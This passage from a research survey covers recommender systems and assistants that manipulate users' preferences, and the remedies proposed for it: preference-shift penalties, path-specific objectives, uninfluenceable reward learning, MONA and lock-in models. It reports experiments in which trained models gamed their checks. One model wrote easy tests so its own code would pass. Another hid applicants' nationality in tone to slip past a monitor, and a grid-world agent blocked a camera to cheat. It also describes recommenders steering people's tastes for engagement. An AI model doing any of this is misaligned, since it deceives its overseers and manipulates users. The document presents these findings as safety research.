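Both distances contain the engagement term, so the formula simplifies. If ν₁ + ν₂ is below 1, the best policy is the one that maximises

Σₜ E[ uₜ^π · xₜ + w₁ (u₀ · xₜ) + w₂ (uₜ^rand · xₜ) ]

with w₁ = ν₁ / (1 − ν₁ − ν₂) and w₂ = ν₂ / (1 − ν₁ − ν₂). Training therefore scores every item three times: by the user's present preferences, by her initial ones, and by those she would have formed under a random feed. The experiments gave the three scores equal weight, which corresponds to setting ν₁ and ν₂ to one third each.

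The paper's training pseudocode has a sign error that would affect anyone implementing the penalty from it. It adds the distance to the reward, while the formulas in the text subtract it. The formulas are correct, since adding the distance would reward the recommender for shifting people's preferences.

Suppose the cooking fan starts at (1, 0). A random feed would have taken her to (0.8, 0.6), so she would have picked up some interest in feuds anyway. The recommender can keep showing her cooking, which leaves her at (1, 0), or steer her to (0, 1.5) and show her feuds.

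| Score of the item shown | Keep showing cooking | Steer her to feuds |
|---|---|---|
| By her present preferences | 1 | 1.5 |
| By her initial preferences, (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| By her random-feed preferences, (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 2.8 | 2.1 |

Engagement alone favours steering, by 1.5 to 1. The summed goal favours leaving her alone, by 2.8 to 2.1.

Steering would win again if the initial and random-feed scores each counted for less than about 0.42 times as much as the engagement score. It would also win at equal weights if her new taste for feuds were stronger than 2.2. The penalty discourages steering, but a recommender will still steer if it can create a strong enough taste.

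### What happened in the simulation

In the experiment, Carroll and colleagues represented preferences and items as angles on a circle. An item scores 1 if it matches the user's preferences exactly and −1 if it is directly opposite. Users' preferences started at around 130°. The simulated users chose more consistently when their preferences were near 80° and especially near 270°. Consistent users are easier to satisfy, so a recommender gains by moving users' preferences toward those regions. This builds Russell's argument about predictable users into the simulation.

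The simulated users' preferences changed according to a rule adapted from economics, in which people drift towards preferences they expect to be easy to satisfy. The users based their expectations on the most common content in their latest slate.

Without a penalty, long-horizon training moved users' preferences far from where they began and concentrated them in one region. A myopic recommender had a weaker version of the same effect. With a random feed, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted towards the other region.

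The researchers then added the penalty. In these first tests, they trained the system using the true rules for how users change, so that errors in a learned model couldn't distort the results. Each figure is a total over a session, averaged across 1,000 sessions.

| Score | Myopic, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Myopic, penalty | Long horizon, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
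| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By random-feed preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The penalty cut the long-horizon system's engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper describes this loss as slight, but a company that depends on advertising would probably disagree. The loss is only about 8% compared with the unpenalised myopic system, so its size depends on which system the platform would otherwise run.

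The penalised policy is judged by the same sum it was trained on, so the rise from 6.33 to 16.05 mostly shows that the training worked. Plots of where users' preferences ended up are better evidence because they aren't part of the score. They show that preferences under the penalised policy stayed closer to their starting point and to the path they follow under a random feed.

The last column also shows that the penalised feed scored 6.21 under users' initial preferences but only 5.28 under their present ones. On average, the system served users' past preferences better than their current ones. That may be right for someone whom a feed has drawn into conspiracy theories, but it would annoy someone who had simply outgrown her old tastes.

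Adding the penalty raised the myopic system's engagement from 5.71 to 6.20. This doesn't imply that the penalty would raise engagement elsewhere, because a myopic system doesn't plan for later engagement, and Carroll and colleagues describe its behaviour under the penalty as somewhat arbitrary.

All of these results come from a very small simulation. The recommender had six kinds of slate to choose from, every user had to pick something, and each training run took less than half an hour on a laptop.

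### When the user model is learned

A real developer doesn't know the rules by which users change, so the researchers repeated the test with networks fitted to simulated sessions of ten steps each, using 7,500 sessions for training and 2,500 for checking. The networks had access only to slates and choices, as a platform would. The table compares the true sum for each long-horizon policy with the learned model's estimate.

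| Policy | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on the true users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalty, trained on the true users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| No penalty, trained in the learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalty, trained in the learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalty worked almost as well as before, with a true sum of 15.52 instead of 16.05. The learned model also rated both penalised policies far above both unpenalised ones, which is what a developer most needs from it.

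The learned model's estimates of size were much worse. For the unpenalised policy trained in it, the estimated sum was more than twice the true one. It also estimated that this policy's items would score 1.48 under users' random-feed preferences, when the true figure was −1.83. A developer relying on that estimate would conclude that unsteered users would have mildly liked the feed, when they would have disliked it. The learned model is therefore more useful for comparing policies than for deciding whether any one of them is safe.

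### If the choice model is wrong

The network infers preferences from choices, so wrong assumptions about how people choose lead to wrong estimates of what they want. If people tend to click whatever is at the top of the screen and the choice model leaves this out, the network will infer that they like whatever the platform put there.

Carroll and colleagues tested their estimates with a moderately wrong choice model, which used incorrect values of β for different preferences. The estimates remained close to the best possible ones, though larger errors in the model made them worse. A wrong choice model also predicted held-out choices less accurately. A platform can measure this accuracy, so a developer can try several choice models and keep the one that predicts best.

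But good predictions don't prove that the estimated preferences are right. A user with preferences (1, 0) and a β of 2 makes the same choices as one with preferences (2, 0) and a β of 1, yet the formula gives the second user twice the engagement from a cooking video. The penalty compares such scores across different versions of a person, so this kind of error could change which policy ranks first without showing up in any choice data.

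One choice model may also fit some people and not others. *From Monolith to Mosaic* (Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera, 2025) compared simulated film choices with what people chose to watch on their own, and found that a single model for everyone had clear limitations. Developers should check prediction errors separately for different kinds of user, because a low average error can hide a group for whom the penalty is based on the wrong preferences.

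### If a random feed is a poor stand-in for no system

A random feed also influences people. In the simulation, it moved their preferences away from where they started, and Jiang and colleagues also found some drift under random recommendations. Few people would want to use a random feed, and what they do when they give up on it matters too.

Keeping preferences close to the path they would take under a random feed can mean keeping them close to something bad. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2024) modelled a recommender that never shows harmful content, but whose users may find it on their own when they reject a suggestion and look for something else. The study took the tastes of 100 real users from a film-rating dataset and counted a film as harmful if a parental guide rated it "severe" on violence or a similar category.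 In all five genres tested, users chose harmful films most often under a random feed. For science fiction, they picked a harmful film 12.9% of the time under the random feed, compared with 5.4% under a feed that matched their original tastes.

A platform may also lack the data to estimate the random-feed path. Half the sessions that Carroll and colleagues used for training came from a feed that showed an even mix of all content 80% of the time, so the network had plenty of nearly random examples. Ordinary platform logs instead come from recommenders optimized for clicks.

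A developer can test whether the results depend on the baseline by calculating the penalty against several baselines, such as a chronological feed and a random one, and checking whether the ranking of policies changes. A more direct test is to give a random feed to one small group of users, pay another group to stay off the platform, and compare what the two groups later choose from the same list. If their choices differ, the random feed isn't a good substitute for having no system.

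### If the penalty blocks improvement

If the restaurant feuds in the two-item example were mathematics lessons, a pupil who starts at (1, 0) could come to enjoy mathematics at (0, 1.5), yet keeping her on cooking would still score higher on the summed goal, by 2.8 to 2.1. The formula does not distinguish a good new interest from a bad one. Carroll and colleagues accept that, because their list of safe shifts is incomplete, the method will penalise some harmless policies.

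The penalty can even work against a change that the feed didn't cause. Suppose the pupil takes an evening class, loses interest in cooking and ends up at (0, 1), and the simulation didn't predict this. A mathematics lesson now scores 1 + 0 + 0.6 = 1.6, and a cooking video scores 0 + 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, so the feed keeps offering her cooking videos even though she no longer cares about cooking.

In a live system, this would show up as people searching for things the feed doesn't offer. Auditors have developed more formal measures. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) considers a user who likes cat videos and becomes interested in dog videos. Its metrics help show whether narrow recommendations come from the recommender or from the user's own past behaviour. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) applies a measure called Barrier-to-Exit to real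 data on Amazon's book recommendations. The measure is higher when a recommender makes it harder for users to change their preferences. A developer could calculate it with and without the penalty. If the penalty raises it, users probably find it harder to change their preferences when the penalty is applied.

Asking people directly could prevent some of this. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) criticises treating any significant change in preferences as manipulation, and suggests asking users about their meta-preferences, their preferences about what they come to prefer. If a pupil says she wants to get into mathematics, the developer has grounds to exempt mathematics from the penalty.

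### If the policy exploits errors in the user model

Training favors policies that score well in the simulation, including those that do so only because the simulation is wrong. If the learned model mistakenly predicts that a certain sequence of slates won't change people's preferences, a policy can use that sequence to shift them without being penalized.

The results with the learned model may show this. Evaluated in the learned model, the penalised policy trained there scored slightly higher than the one trained on the true users, at 15.15 against 14.87. Evaluated on the true users, it scored lower, at 15.52 against 16.05. A policy that had learned to exploit its simulator would produce this pattern, but the differences are small and other explanations are possible.

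A developer can look for the problem before launch by fitting a second user model to separate data and scoring the finished policy with both. A policy that does well only in the model it trained on is probably exploiting that model's errors. The developer can also check whether the simulated sessions resemble logged ones, because the model's predictions are least reliable where it has no examples. After launch, the warning sign would be that predictions of users' choices are less accurate under the new feed than they were under the old one.

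### Later penalties and limits

Later work has mostly changed what the penalty applies to, or replaced it with a limit. Chee and colleagues penalise harm instead of change. Their recommender maximises

P(click) − λ × P(harmful choice)

where λ (lambda) sets how much harm matters. They prove that if users' tastes never change, the best policy is the same for every value of λ, and consists of showing whatever the user is most likely to click. This is because each click on a harmless suggestion keeps the user from going off and finding something harmful. A company could add such a term to a recommender that treats its users as fixed, announce that it was now optimising for safety, and end up with exactly the feed it had before.

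The penalty matters once tastes move towards whatever people consume. For science fiction, a policy that planned for changing tastes led to more clicks than one that assumed fixed tastes (81% against 75%) and fewer harmful choices (3.7% against 5.4%). Retraining alone did not achieve this. Chee and colleagues also studied a procedure that finds the best feed for the user's present tastes, works out where her tastes will settle, and repeats. Each round treats her tastes as fixed, so the penalty weight λ again has no effect, and they prove that the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. Many platforms update their recommenders in roughly this way.

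Unlike a penalty, the bounded-influence condition that Kanwal and Tran propose rules out any shift beyond a set limit, however much engagement it would produce. In the two-item example, the straight-line distance from the random-feed preferences (0.8, 0.6) is 1.20 for the steered preferences (0, 1.5) and 0.63 for the unsteered preferences (1, 0). A limit of 1 would rule out steering however strong the new taste became. Where preferences can't be observed, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing what people would choose in one fixed situation under each policy. They haven't tested any of this, and a hard limit would block the mathematics lessons as well as the feuds.

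Other researchers let the user set the limit. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models someone whose opinion moves with what she clicks. Her opinion can drift far from where it started if she always clicks, and it drifts back if she gradually uses the feed less. With an adaptive strategy, she can decide how much drift to tolerate and still click at a moderate rate. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) analyses such strategies for people in a social network. In practice, a user would have to notice the drift, and the experiments with biased writing assistants suggest that people are bad at this, since participants misremembered what they used to think.

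### Testing a penalty on real users

By late 2026, nobody had published a test of a preference-shift penalty on real users. One obstacle is that developers can check predicted clicks against real ones but can't observe the preferences that the penalty depends on. Old logs don't solve this problem, because they don't record how people would have reacted to items they were never shown, as Chee and colleagues point out.

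Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, came closer to real data, though they measured shifts without penalising them. They used simulated users fitted to logs from a search engine and from games made by the company NetEase. Before any recommender was involved, they showed each simulated user every item on its own and recorded how likely a click was. This gave a ranking of favourites to compare with later ones. Their measure of preference shift is

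shift = 1 − (1 − p) × Σ_d p^(d−1) × (items shared by the two top-d lists) / d

The sum runs over list lengths *d* of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and *p* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the weight falls for longer lists. A result of 0 means the favourites are the same as before, and 1 means they are entirely different.

With the game data, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning to get clicks achieved a click rate of 55% and a shift of 0.77. A recommender that ranked items only by users' initial preferences achieved a click rate of 44% and still produced a shift of 0.65. Most of the measured change therefore happened without any optimisation for clicks, and a developer who reported only the 0.77 would greatly overstate the optimisation's effect. Zhu and colleagues conclude from their results that real users can be manipulated, but the users in these tests were neural networks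 imitating logs. Zhu and colleagues also recommend that future recommenders maximise performance under a limit on manipulation, but they do not build one.

A platform could run the missing test by randomly assigning people to its usual feed, a penalised feed or a random feed, and having everyone choose from the same fixed list of items before and after. The user model should forecast each group's choices from that list. If the forecasts for the usual feed are wrong, the penalty rests on a faulty model and there is little point in tuning the penalty's weights. If they are right, the penalised group's choices should end up closer to the random-feed group's than the usual group's do. Interviews with the people whose tastes moved least would help show whether the penalty had protected them or held them back.

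## Removing the incentive instead of penalising its effects

A preference-shift penalty still lets a recommender gain from changing people's tastes if the new tastes are strong enough, and the penalty depends on preferences that nobody can observe. The alternative is to design training so that changing people's tastes earns no reward, however strong the new tastes are.

### Path-specific objectives

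Some things are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call them "delicate". Political beliefs are an example, since a developer would struggle to write down which beliefs a feed ought to produce. The method lets a system respond to a delicate variable but gives no credit for reward that comes from changing it. For a video feed, it takes four steps:

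1. Draw a causal diagram with the two routes described earlier: from a recommendation through what the user watches now to the reward, and from a recommendation through her preferences to later rewards.
2. Mark her preferences as delicate, and delete every arrow that leads from the system's choices into them, directly or through what she watches.
3. Choose a natural course for her preferences, such as how they would develop after a default recommendation.
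4. Score each possible recommendation by simulating everything else as usual while her preferences follow the natural course.

If *a* is the recommendation and ā is the default, then

score(a) = E[ r₀ + r₁ + … | the system does a, preferences develop as under ā ]

A system can have an instrumental control incentive over a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that variable, to its reward. Step 2 breaks every such chain through her preferences.

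For example, suppose the cooking fan watches each cooking video for six minutes, the first feud video for two and each later feud video for ten. Suppose also that the natural course is for her taste to stay the same.

| Plan | Ordinary total (minutes) | Path-specific total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Three cooking videos | 18 | 18 |
| Three feud videos | 22 | 6 |

Ordinary training favours feud videos, and path-specific training favours cooking videos. If a friend got the user hooked on feud videos over a weekend, the next path-specific calculation could start from her new taste. Three feud videos would then score 30, and the feed would switch to them. With a preference-shift penalty, the feed could keep offering her cooking videos.

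Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts, with a person blocking the short path beside a river. The long way earns 1, and the short way earns 10 once the path is clear. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person will stay put, so it goes the long way. When the experimenters made a tenth of its moves random, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path. They consider this ability to adapt to accidental changes desirable in many cases. In a feed, however, a taste instilled by accident could become the starting point for later recommendations.

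The developer has to know which variables are delicate, how they affect and are affected by everything else, and what their natural course would be. The most principled way to estimate that course is to simulate the user under a policy the developer trusts, such as a random feed. Cruder options are to apply a rule for how tastes usually develop or to assume that they don't change. The developer also needs a simulated user to calculate path-specific scores over more than one step, because no real user can watch a month of feuds and keep the tastes of someone who didn't. Simulating the natural course requires much the same forecasts as a penalty does.

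Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had built. They treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, since a site may fairly earn loyalty through good service. All three ways of setting the natural course reduced the drift in interests by the end of training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Interests still drifted, and even a completely random policy caused some drift. Swapping learners between environments slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it by making the predictions more accurate.

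A simpler version rewards the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for her actual clicks. *Agent Incentives* (2021) shows that this removes the incentive to change her opinions if the predictions leave out the effect of earlier posts. If a platform refitted the model to her latest clicks every week, her changed opinions would affect the reward again and the incentive could return.

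### Reward learning that the system can't steer

An assistant often has to learn what someone wants while already acting for them, and how it asks can affect the answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Success as a banker scores 10 under the banker goal, and success as a doctor scores 1 under the doctor goal. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother leads to a score of 10 and asking the father to a score of 1. The child therefore chooses its goal while appearing to learn it. Even if asking the mother took a point off the score under both goals, the child would still do better by asking her, scoring 9 instead of 1.

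A learning process is riggable if the learner's policy can change which reward function it should expect to end up with. It is unriggable if

Σ_h P(h | π) × R̄(h)

is the same for every policy π. Here *h* is a complete history of actions and observations, and R̄(h) is the average of the reward functions that the learner considers possible after that history, weighted by their probabilities.

An agent can still have an incentive to manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides which colour an agent plays at chess, and the agent earns a point if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one the agent wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is easier than winning, so the agent reverses the rule.

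Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition. A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the learner can discover but not alter:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where μ (mu) is one way the world might be. If the parents are certain to agree, for example, asking either one only reveals what both already think.

A riggable learner may also avoid evidence. In a small simulation, both parents would have said "doctor", and each move reduced the reward by 0.1. Before asking, the learner gave each goal a 50% chance, so it expected a reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 from going straight for the banker's money, and it never asked. Under the doctor goal, its reward was −0.1, when it could have been 0.9. An assistant could similarly gain by never asking Alice whether she still wants to eat well, if her answer would commit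 it to a harder task.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe two ways to build uninfluenceable learning. One of them, direct learning, treats the user's intended goal as a fixed unknown and the user's statements as evidence about it. If a user, Alice, says fast food is fine after a week of soothing messages, the system should give that statement little weight. The developer has to specify in advance how likely she would be to say it under each possible goal, because the intended goal never appears in the data and so the system can't learn this itself.

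The other way is to have the system pursue the goal that the user would have stated if the system had followed a fixed, safe policy. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to a reward written in an envelope. An agent that must maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own reward, but it gains nothing by doing so when it must maximise what someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. The developer doesn't have to model how manipulated people talk, but the system must be able to predict what would have happened without its influence.

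Both designs can still reward a system for extracting information, in the worst case by interrogating the user, and both can ignore a sincere change of mind. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so developers must settle a great deal beforehand. That requirement is hard to reconcile with a chatbot that keeps learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

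### Why remedies for reward tampering don't carry over to users

Everitt and colleagues were mainly concerned with agents that interfere with their own reward function or the feedback that trains it. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most of the remedies fail when the system changes a user rather than the reward function. A recommender's reward function is usually a fixed rule, such as one point per click. Changing a user alters how they respond to recommendations but leaves that rule intact.

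Two assumptions behind the remedies then fail. The first is that the system's actions can't alter the intended goal, but recommendations can alter a user's opinions. The second is that this hidden goal doesn't affect what happens next in the environment, but a user's opinions affect her clicks, which a recommender must record to learn what to show her. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that neither direct learning nor the counterfactual design transfers to recommenders.

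They accept that a frozen model of the user's preferences could transfer in theory. But the model would have to be detailed enough to replace real clicks, and it would need a way to represent changes the user makes herself. Otherwise, someone who took up politics on her own would keep getting a feed designed for her old interests.

The argument against adding one of these remedies to an ordinary click-maximising recommender is strong. A developer can answer the first objection by aiming for what the user wanted on a particular date, which later recommendations can't change, but this ties the system to old preferences. Path-specific objectives avoid the second objection because they allow preferences to affect clicks, but they still depend on the kind of user model that Kasirzadeh and Evans consider an unsolved problem.

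### Short horizons with an overseer's foresight

A developer without a good user model can instead stop training on later rewards. A short horizon is no guarantee by itself, since clickbait pays at once, and it also makes a system worse at tasks that need planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to restore some foresight. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Each action's score is

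immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without observing what it leads to. Training maximises this score one step at a time.

In the earlier clickbait example, a purely myopic system shows clickbait because it scores 8 today and news scores only 5. An overseer who foresees that clickbait will lower the next story's score by four points can give it an approval of −4. Clickbait then scores 4, so the system shows news.

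Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to win approval for the current action, including by misleading the overseer.

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward depended on whether the tests were correct, but not on whether they were thorough. The model could therefore influence the standard for its later work, much as a recommender can influence the user who judges its later recommendations. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write very easy tests, and its code did well on those but badly on a separate set. Training with MONA on the same rewards produced a lower measured score but better code.

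In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them based on the rewritten text. The researchers had set up the task so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English instead of Welsh. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality almost never caught this. With MONA, nationality did not affect the decisions.

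The hidden signals came back when the researchers based approval on outcomes. They had a frozen model make the loan decision from the rewritten text and used the result as the approval score. The trained model then learned to influence the frozen one. Approval based on a simulated user's later clicks would have the same flaw, because changing the simulated user would earn approval. Even a human overseer whose job was to predict watch time would approve of the first feud video if she foresaw the new taste. She needs a standard for what influence is acceptable, and MONA doesn't provide one.

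MONA also requires steps small enough for the overseer to judge, and it can't prevent bad behaviour that earns reward within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example. The chatbots that learned to encourage harmful habits, despite safety data and filtering, encouraged them within one or two turns, so a shorter horizon would have helped little. Approval from someone other than the user might help, but only if that person recognised the flattery.

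The main drawback of MONA is that training won't favour a good plan if the overseer can't see its value. Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Training with MONA would probably not have produced it. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised developers of existing systems to try better monitoring first, and presented MONA as preparation for much more capable systems.

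A feed makes far too many choices for people to judge each one, so software would have to learn to give the approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this in a grid world from the original study, where an agent should push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the original data, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary training. Under MONA with a perfect overseer, it never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. With learned approval, Heath's best agent never cheated either, but did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might improve the result or bring back the cheating. An agent that mostly fails also has few chances to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety.

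### Changing people without an incentive

All three approaches change what training rewards, but a system can still change people as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues' paper on path-specific objectives calls a variable "stable" if side effects are unlikely to harm it, and the method it proposes is safe only for delicate variables that are also stable. The paper compares such a variable to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives fumbling. Political preferences might qualify, since people already face influence from many directions. It is hard to prove that preferences are stable, though one bad case can show that they are not.

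A recommender with no incentive to change a user can still push her consistently in one direction as a side effect. Suppose the videos that interest her most today also happen to radicalise her. The recommender will keep choosing them because they interest her, and each one will radicalise her further. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) makes the general point that an incentive to control one variable can systematically lead to the same decisions as an incentive to control another.

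Suppose Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when a developer freezes the model of his preferences. The system now gains nothing by changing them. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the best policy under the frozen preferences is to keep influencing him, even though he would return to his original outlook if the system did nothing. MONA has a similar weakness, because an overseer who finds nothing wrong with any single video may approve a sequence that changes the user.

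### Choosing between a penalty and a removed incentive

Removing the incentive is better when the main worry is a capable system that plans to change people, and ordinary exposure to its output does little harm. The developer doesn't have to decide how large a preference shift is acceptable, and a path-specific system can still adapt when users change their own preferences. If the developer has no good user model but competent people can judge individual actions, as with some chat assistants, MONA is more practical than a path-specific objective.

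A penalty is better when side effects are the problem, because it can count a preference shift regardless of its cause. For example, a feed that strengthens every taste it serves needs a limit on the shift itself. To use a penalty, the developer must be able to forecast preferences well enough to rank policies and have a baseline worth staying close to.

Neither a penalty nor a path-specific objective suits a product that is meant to change people. If a pupil comes to love mathematics, a penalty counts that change against the AI tutor, and a path-specific objective gives no credit for it. A teacher giving approval can at least distinguish a new interest in mathematics from one in restaurant feuds.

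When a system is both capable and likely to cause harmful side effects, a developer should use both methods. Increasing the weights in the 2022 penalty from Carroll and colleagues isn't quite enough. When ν₁ and ν₂ are both one half, the user's present preferences no longer count in the scoring. In the earlier two-item example, cooking then scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 and feuds score 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, however strong her new taste becomes. But she still picks items according to her real tastes, so the recommender gains if her tastes stay close to what they were. A cleaner combination would predict both her picks and her engagement along the natural course, then subtract a separate penalty for the forecast shift in her real preferences.

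A platform that has removed the incentive should still compare the choices its users make from a fixed list with those of a comparison group. If the two groups' choices keep diverging, side effects are a likely cause, and the platform has good reason to add a penalty.

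## Checking whether a system can lock in values it instilled

A value or belief is locked in when it persists because the system keeps restoring or confirming it, so that later evidence or reflection no longer changes it. A value can also outlast the influence that produced it without being locked in. Someone who discovered cooking through a video feed and still loves it ten years later may simply like cooking. To check for lock-in, a developer has to find out what the system does when a person starts to change her mind, and whether its record of what she wants reflects her own preferences or the system's earlier influence.

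### Training on preferences learned once

The initial-reward objective from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues scores every step by the preferences a person had when the developer fitted the reward model, so it does not reward the system for adapting when those preferences change. If a system learned Bob's preferences while he believed in conspiracy theories, and he later stopped believing them, the system would turn him back into a believer.

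A system can also prevent the change of mind. Carroll and colleagues describe a thought experiment in Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together. A person can put onions into pots or deliver finished soups, and she comes to like whichever task she does. If θ is the weight she puts on onions, each onion she adds changes θ to (1 + θ)/2, and each soup she delivers changes it to θ/2. If she starts at 0, caring only about soups, a single onion would raise θ to 0.5, and she might then want to split the work differently. A robot trained on her initial preferences is rewarded for the soups she delivers but not for her enjoyment of onions, so it gains by blocking her way to the first onion, even when using that onion would raise the team's score.

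Someone looking at the game's records would find a player with very stable tastes and no instance of the robot overruling a change of mind. Stable preferences under a system are therefore weak evidence that it leaves people free to change, unless those people also had the experiences that might have changed their preferences.

The natural remedy is to relearn the person's preferences from time to time. Carroll and colleagues warn that this may not be enough, because someone whom the system has already changed may sincerely reaffirm the new preference. They also analyse a system that replans at every step using the person's current preferences. If Bob recovers by chance, this system leaves him alone, which is an improvement. But while he believes the theories, it keeps him believing them. Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. The system would encourage him, stop once he hated writing,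 and start again when his old ambition returned.

The lock-in described here involves one person and one system. Carroll and colleagues call it "reward lock-in" to distinguish it from the older idea of value lock-in across whole societies. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) deals with false beliefs that spread through a population of users.

### A model of gradual influence

Bob and Derek switch between two states, whereas most people change by degrees. Tomašev and colleagues built a model in which a user and her assistant adjust to each other a little at a time. It has three quantities:

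- *V*, the user's values.
- *M*, the assistant's model of her values.
- *E*, the values that would serve her best in her present surroundings.

Each is a list of numbers, but a single number is enough to see how the model works. It could be the weight she gives to her career compared with her family. At every step,

V(t+1) = V(t) + α[M(t) − V(t)] + w[E(t) − V(t)]

M(t+1) = M(t) + λ[V(t) − M(t)]

The assistant pulls the user towards its model of her at rate α (alpha), experience corrects her at rate *w*, and the assistant learns from her at rate λ (lambda). The default rates are 0.1 for α and λ and 0.05 for *w*. The full version adds the influence of friends and some random exploration. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though they concede that this usage isn't standard and that one could see α as a kind of AI influence.

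### When experience doesn't correct the user

Suppose *w* is 0, as it might nearly be for a matter of taste or a political question that never touches the user's life. Tomašev and colleagues don't work out this case, but the answer follows from their equations. In one step, λV changes by λα(M − V) and αM changes by αλ(V − M). These cancel, so λV + αM never changes. Meanwhile the gap between *V* and *M* shrinks by the same proportion at every step, and both end at

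(λV₀ + αM₀) / (λ + α)

where V₀ and M₀ are the starting values. With both rates at 0.1, a user who starts at 0 and an assistant that wrongly starts at 1 meet in the middle.

| Step | User's values | Assistant's model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

The measured misalignment falls to almost zero. Half of the improvement comes from the assistant learning about the user, and half from the user adopting the assistant's mistake. A developer who tracked only how well the assistant predicted the user would see steady progress and could not tell the two causes apart.

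The share of the initial mistake that becomes the user's own value is α/(α + λ), where α is the rate at which the assistant influences the user and λ is the rate at which it learns the user's values. This share is one-fifth if the assistant learns four times as fast as it influences, and four-fifths if the rates are reversed.

Even on matters where experience could correct the user, she may learn about that experience through the assistant. One extension of the model replaces *E* with what she perceives, (1 − φ)E + φM, where φ (phi) is the share of her information about the world that comes through the assistant. This has the same effect as raising α to α + φw and lowering *w* to (1 − φ)w. If everything she learns comes through the assistant (φ = 1), experience no longer corrects her. With the default rates, the assistant's pull then rises to 0.15, and she adopts 60% of its initial mistake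 instead of half.

### When the assistant's model is frozen

Now suppose that experience does correct the user but the assistant never updates, so λ is 0. This case, too, is a consequence of the equations that the paper doesn't spell out. She stops moving when the two pulls balance, at

V = (αM + wE) / (α + w)

With α at 0.1 and *w* at 0.05, she settles two-thirds of the way from the values that suit her surroundings to the assistant's model. If half of her information comes through the assistant, she settles five-sixths of the way there. This meets the definition of lock-in because more experience of the same kind will never move her further.

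Freezing the model may remove the incentive to change her, but the model still pulls her toward it. The only advantage over the previous case is that the disagreement stays visible, because she remains a third of the distance between *M* and *E* away from the model.

A model that keeps learning can have the same effect if something else holds it in place. In another extension, the developer's fixed values also pull on *M*. If they pull as strongly as the user does, and the other rates stay at their defaults, the user's preferences end up halfway between those that suit her surroundings and those the developer chose.

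### When the surroundings keep changing

Tomašev and colleagues do analyse what happens when *E* moves steadily in one direction, say because the economy or family life is changing. If it moves by *v* per step, then in the long run

user's distance from E = v(α + λ) / (λw)

gap between user and assistant = v / λ

Without an assistant, the user would trail by *v*/*w*, which is 0.04 when *v* is 0.002 and the other settings are at their defaults. The assistant doubles this to 0.08.

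| Alignment strength α | User's distance from E | Assistant's distance from E | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

A developer can measure the last column most easily, but α has no effect on it. An assistant that holds its user back by a factor of six predicts her exactly as well as one with no influence. To detect the difference, the developer needs a comparison group of people who face the same changes without the assistant.

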